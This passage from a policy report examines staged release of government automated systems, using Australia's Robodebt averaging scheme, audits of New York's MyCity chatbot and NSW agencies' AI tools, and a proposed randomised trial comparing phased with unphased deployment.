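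In an illustrative case, someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses their job, and claims benefits from January to June. They correctly report no income for those six months. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, their pay comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government asked people in this position to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

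In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt based on such averaging was unlawful, and it abandoned the scheme in 2020. The scheme had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices, and its 2023 report called the scheme "crude and cruel".

Robodebt applied one calculation and used no language model. It had little autonomy in choosing its own steps, although it did act without an official checking each debt. An assessment based mainly on how sophisticated or independent a system is would have rated it as fairly safe, whereas one based on impact would have taken into account that it demanded money from people who had very little. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that rules written by hand can also discriminate, even when everybody can read them.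 Their example is a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may catch women on maternity leave.

A silent run would plausibly have exposed the error. Officials could have calculated debts for a few hundred people and compared them with those people's payslips, without sending any letters. The error would have shown up for anyone with irregular work. But the royal commission also found that officials had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. As with MyCity, the government continued despite a warning, so a test would have helped only if a bad result had stopped the scheme. A stage gate should therefore require written legal approval as well as a low error rate.

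### What auditors say about stalled and unchecked systems

New York's technology office already had a policy that resembles a stage gate. Before release, public applications had to pass performance tests and get approval from the office's quality assurance director and the project managers. When auditors asked for the test results and approvals for the latest MyCity releases, the office couldn't document that the releases had met this standard.

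The office later supplied recent tests, in which the chatbot's button on the landing page took more than 24 seconds to load. The New York City Comptroller applied the policy's limit for simple actions, an average of three seconds. The office replied that loading the chatbot was a complex action, with a limit of 30 seconds. Speed matters much less than unlawful advice, but the tests show how even a written gate can fail. The office that built the system also approved it, and could argue afterwards about which threshold applied.

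The comptroller recommended structured attempts to make the chatbot fail. The technology office said it already did this and rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. By then, the city council had passed a law to create an independent office that would assess the city's algorithms, take public complaints and arrange corrections. The new office was due to open by June 2026, and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six staff, but City & State found no sign of it in July. Meanwhile, the city was expanding other uses of AI, such as sensors that analyse traffic.

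iTnews' *NSW auditor* reports that auditors in the Australian state of New South Wales counted 357 AI tools, some still in pilot, in 21 of the state's 26 largest departments and agencies. Fewer than half of the 21 had their own formal AI policy. The auditors were concerned that the statewide rules may not be detailed enough for agencies whose use of AI is more advanced.

Only 15 of the 21 kept a central list of their AI tools. The other six would struggle to say how many of their pilots had stalled or had entered everyday use without approval. Even a good list may not show this if it leaves out planned end dates for pilots, as the US federal inventory does.

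Stalling isn't always a failure, since an agency that stops a bad project after a pilot has used the pilot correctly. MyCity's chatbot was the worst case because its development stalled while it stayed open to the public.

### Has anyone compared phased with unphased release?

No study appears to have compared phased with unphased release of government AI. Randomised trials such as the one in Nairobi's clinics compare staff who have a tool with staff who don't, so they don't measure the effect of phasing. Utah is releasing its prescription-renewal agent in phases, but no similar state released the same agent all at once, so there is no direct comparison.

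MyCity and GOV.UK Chat come closest to a natural comparison, since both answer the public's questions from official web pages. GOV.UK Chat, which was released in stages, has done much better so far. But New York launched MyCity in 2023, when models were much weaker, and GOV.UK Chat improved partly because it could use newer models. The British team also did far more user research and may have been better at building software. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

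A national government could test phased deployment fairly. If 40 councils wanted the same permit agent, it could randomly choose 20 to go through a silent run and a limited live pilot, while the others launched after ordinary software testing. Independent reviewers would count the serious errors that reached applicants in each group over two years, along with the costs and the months of delay. The councils that launched directly would still need a shutdown switch and an appeals process, because it would be wrong to deny their residents basic protection for an experiment. The study would therefore measure only what the stages add to those protections.
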